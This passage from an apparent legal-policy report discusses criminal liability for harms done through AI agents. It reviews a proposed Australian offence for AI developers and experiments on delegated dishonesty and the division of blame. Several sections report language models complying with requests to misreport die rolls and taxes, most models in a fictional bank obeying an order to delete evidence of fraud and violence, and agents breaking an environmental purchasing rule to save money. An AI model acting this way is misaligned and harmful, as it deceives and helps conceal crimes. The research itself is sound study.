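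The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed time limits. Such a duty would directly address OpenAI's delay, because a company that knew of a breach and failed to report it would be guilty of that failure, whether or not anyone had the guilty mind required for the breach itself.

The eighth recommendation asks officials to explore criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a new offence for companies that develop AI models. A company would commit the offence if its model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The British offence of failing to prevent fraud requires a person to have committed a fraud, whereas the Australian proposal requires only harmful conduct by a model, so prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee or decide whether software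 can be dishonest.

Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun suits this kind of offence. The father in the Law Commission's shotgun example may be guilty of manslaughter but is not guilty of murder. Similarly, the proposed offence would punish a developer for poor precautions without treating it as a hacker.

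Much would depend on what counts as harm. Albanese called the Medicare incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy and did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would have breached the proposed laws. If reading program files and leaving a test file on a server is not harmful enough, the offence would not cover the incident that prompted it. The proposal is also aimed at companies that develop models, so in the gym case it could apply to the developer of the assistant's model, but not to the user or to a separate business that only sold the assistant.

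## Experiments on whether delegating to AI changes honesty and blame

Arguments for extending criminal liability to delegated acts rest partly on the claims that people use go-betweens to avoid feeling or looking guilty, and that the public still sees a wrong when the law convicts nobody. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly with small payments or invented stories, so no participant committed a crime or faced a real court.

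### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people could cheat for money. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

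In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| How the participant made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95 percent |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75 percent |
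| Chose example data to train the program | About 50 percent |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

The dial figure partly reflects how the researchers classified participants. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so someone who set it one notch away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the false reports instead.

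Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated regardless of how they gave instructions. Participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern either. People cheated more when a machine did the reporting, but the experiments do not establish that they chose the machine in order to cheat.

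The dial was also less vague than it looks. There was no honest way to earn more than 35 cents, so anyone who chose "maximize profit" could expect false reports. If such reports were a crime, innocent agency would apply to him just as it applies to someone who orders the crime outright. Krook's user differs because there are many lawful ways to make a lot of money. The experiment is more relevant to a user who suspects his agent will break the law and prefers not to know, which may be wilful blindness.

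The result supports aggregation only indirectly. Defenders of aggregation argue that companies will benefit from keeping knowledge divided unless the law combines it, and the experiment suggests that people behave worse when they can avoid dealing with the details. But each participant acted alone and knew what he had told the program, so there was no divided knowledge to combine.

In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A manager who chose a dishonest agent this way at work could hardly deny knowing about the risk of further dishonest reports.

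### Whether the go-between refuses

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a tax version, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people wanted human agents to declare slightly more of their income than machines, on average 85.0 percent compared with 82.9 percent.

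The human and AI agents differed much more. When instructed to be completely dishonest, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, although they lost money by refusing. The language models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had limited effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own instructions worked best.

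This matters for innocent agency because crimes are harder to commit when people refuse to help. The man in *Butt* had to deceive the bookkeeper, who might have refused to enter figures he knew were false. Someone whose software will enter false figures on request does not need to deceive or recruit a helper. Only the user can then be punished for the false entry, which is a good reason to treat him as the perpetrator. However, the experiment did not test deception. The human agents could read their instructions, so those who complied were more like accomplices than innocent agents.

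The models in that study are now old, and later tests have had more mixed results. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional bank. One employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and writes to a colleague that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the AI that the problem has been "taken care of... permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

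The models obeyed in 105 of 160 runs. In 85 of those, their written reasoning acknowledged the fraud or the violence. Four models never obeyed, including GPT-5.2, which tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also never obeyed, although it had complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. Whether a model helps with a minor lie is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to a violent crime. Rivasseau tested only one story, and some models may have identified it as fiction.

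An agent may also break a rule when nobody asks it to. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for one model to 89.5 percent for another. Compliance fell when a manager asked the agent to put saving money first.

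These results complicate Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal to deter AI agents with sanctions. When the instructions said that the law required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. A system that only compared costs would have bought the cheaper toner. The researchers then added a weak sanction, a $2,400 fine with an audit unlikely, and some models complied less often than they had under the command alone. Compliance by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, although five models still complied every time.

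Okamoto and colleagues also found that the models mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations. If a court treated an agent's stated reasoning as its company's knowledge, it would often find that the company was aware of the rule when it broke it. That would help Diamantis's approach, which compares the agent with an employee. But it would not prove that any manager had read the reasoning, and the regulation existed only in the experiment.

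### Whether people think companies and machines can know

*Guilty Artificial Minds*, by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, is an early test of the claim about public blame. Each of 513 American participants read one version of a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether anyone falls ill, which depends on the weather.

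Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee, and they were equally willing to say that the employee, the company and the robot "knew". Even for the robot, they did not prefer the more cautious option, "had information". When people fell ill, however, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they even blamed it less when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may lead people to look for a human who is really responsible.

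This supports the ordinary idea that a company can know something and deserve blame for it, but not the idea of adding up what employees know, because the story states that the company knew. To test aggregation, researchers would have to compare a company where one employee knew everything with one where two employees each knew half. Another version in which managers had kept the two employees apart would test whether people share Sarch's view that the reason for the separation matters.

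### How people divide blame between users and AI

Later experiments let participants blame more than one party. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot, either a man or an AI system, instead kills surrendering soldiers. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average responsibility rating across the general and the pilot was about the same in both cases. Replacing the human pilot with an AI therefore moved some responsibility to the general, but participants still assigned much of it to the AI, which no court can convict.

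*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) is closer to the cases in this report. The researchers described a person and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts and asked participants to rate the blame each deserved from 0 to 100. The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person carried it out.

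| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The person told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the person to make money, and he chose hacking | 94 | 25 |

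The first row fits innocent agency well, since participants put most of the blame on the person who ordered the crime even though the AI carried it out. The last two rows suggest that people would not excuse a tasker who knowingly commits a crime just because software hired him.

The rating for the user who asked only for money is harder to reconcile with either doctrine. Participants gave him a 50, although he resembles the user in Krook's pyramid scheme example, who has no guilty mind. They may have thought him careless, which would support an offence of poor supervision better than a conviction for hacking. Participants were not asked whether he should be punished or for what, so the study cannot settle this.

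Carro and Lagnado then added the system's developer to the scenario. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that its system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally, although the law would treat the first as aware of a danger and the second as perhaps only negligent. Because the user's request also differed between the versions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

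Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who asked only for money then fell from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same. A defence lawyer might get the same effect by describing every component to the jury in detail. Criminal courts have some protection against this because they do not divide guilt among defendants.

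### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Civil juries often divide fault by percentage. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reported an experiment in which 199 American mock jurors read about accidental harms and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent of the jurors included in the analysis gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror blamed the AI for having "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first" and assigned no separate blame to the company.

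The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. One juror had assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. After the instruction, the juror reduced the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. The company's share would have risen to 55 percent if the juror had transferred the AI's share to it.

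In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user in this way. That count includes jurors who just scaled up everyone else's percentages. Under a stricter measure that corrects for this scaling, the victim or user gained extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent).

This is a reason to prefer rules that specify in advance who is responsible for an AI agent. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy removes one defence, but the experiment suggests that jurors will not automatically hold the company responsible. An offence of failing to take reasonable precautions would at least direct jurors to the company's own conduct. The study concerned compensation for accidents, so its results cannot predict criminal verdicts, but they support Krook's worry that blame may fall on whichever person is easiest to reach.

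### Blame and the wish to punish

People's judgments of responsibility may not match how much they will pay to punish. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend their own money to punish people who had acted selfishly. They considered those who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both equally.

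Delegating a whole task to a machine may protect people from punishment more than taking its advice does. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, participants decided whether someone else's pay would depend on their own performance on a logic task or on an agent's. The agent was either another participant or a program that made mistakes at the same rate. Kneer and Christen report that people who delegated to a machine were punished less than those who delegated to a human. This gives people an incentive to use machines as go-betweens, even if they do not begin with that purpose. The results may differ from those on advice because a person who takes advice still makes the final decision.

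*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that participants also wanted to punish AI systems, even though they doubted that punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. Participants did think the systems could learn from their mistakes, so some may have wanted punishment to correct them. Retraining a system would satisfy that wish without a criminal conviction.

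John Danaher argues that such wishes could create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but can find no suitable target. He fears they will then turn on scapegoats or lose trust in the law. The experiments support his premise that people look for someone to blame, but they did not measure trust in the law. Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* questions whether people's desire for retribution shows that retribution is right. The survey results are also a reason for caution, because if public blame were enough to justify convicting the general who sent the AI pilot, it would also count in favour of convicting the AI, which most philosophers in this debate consider a mistake.
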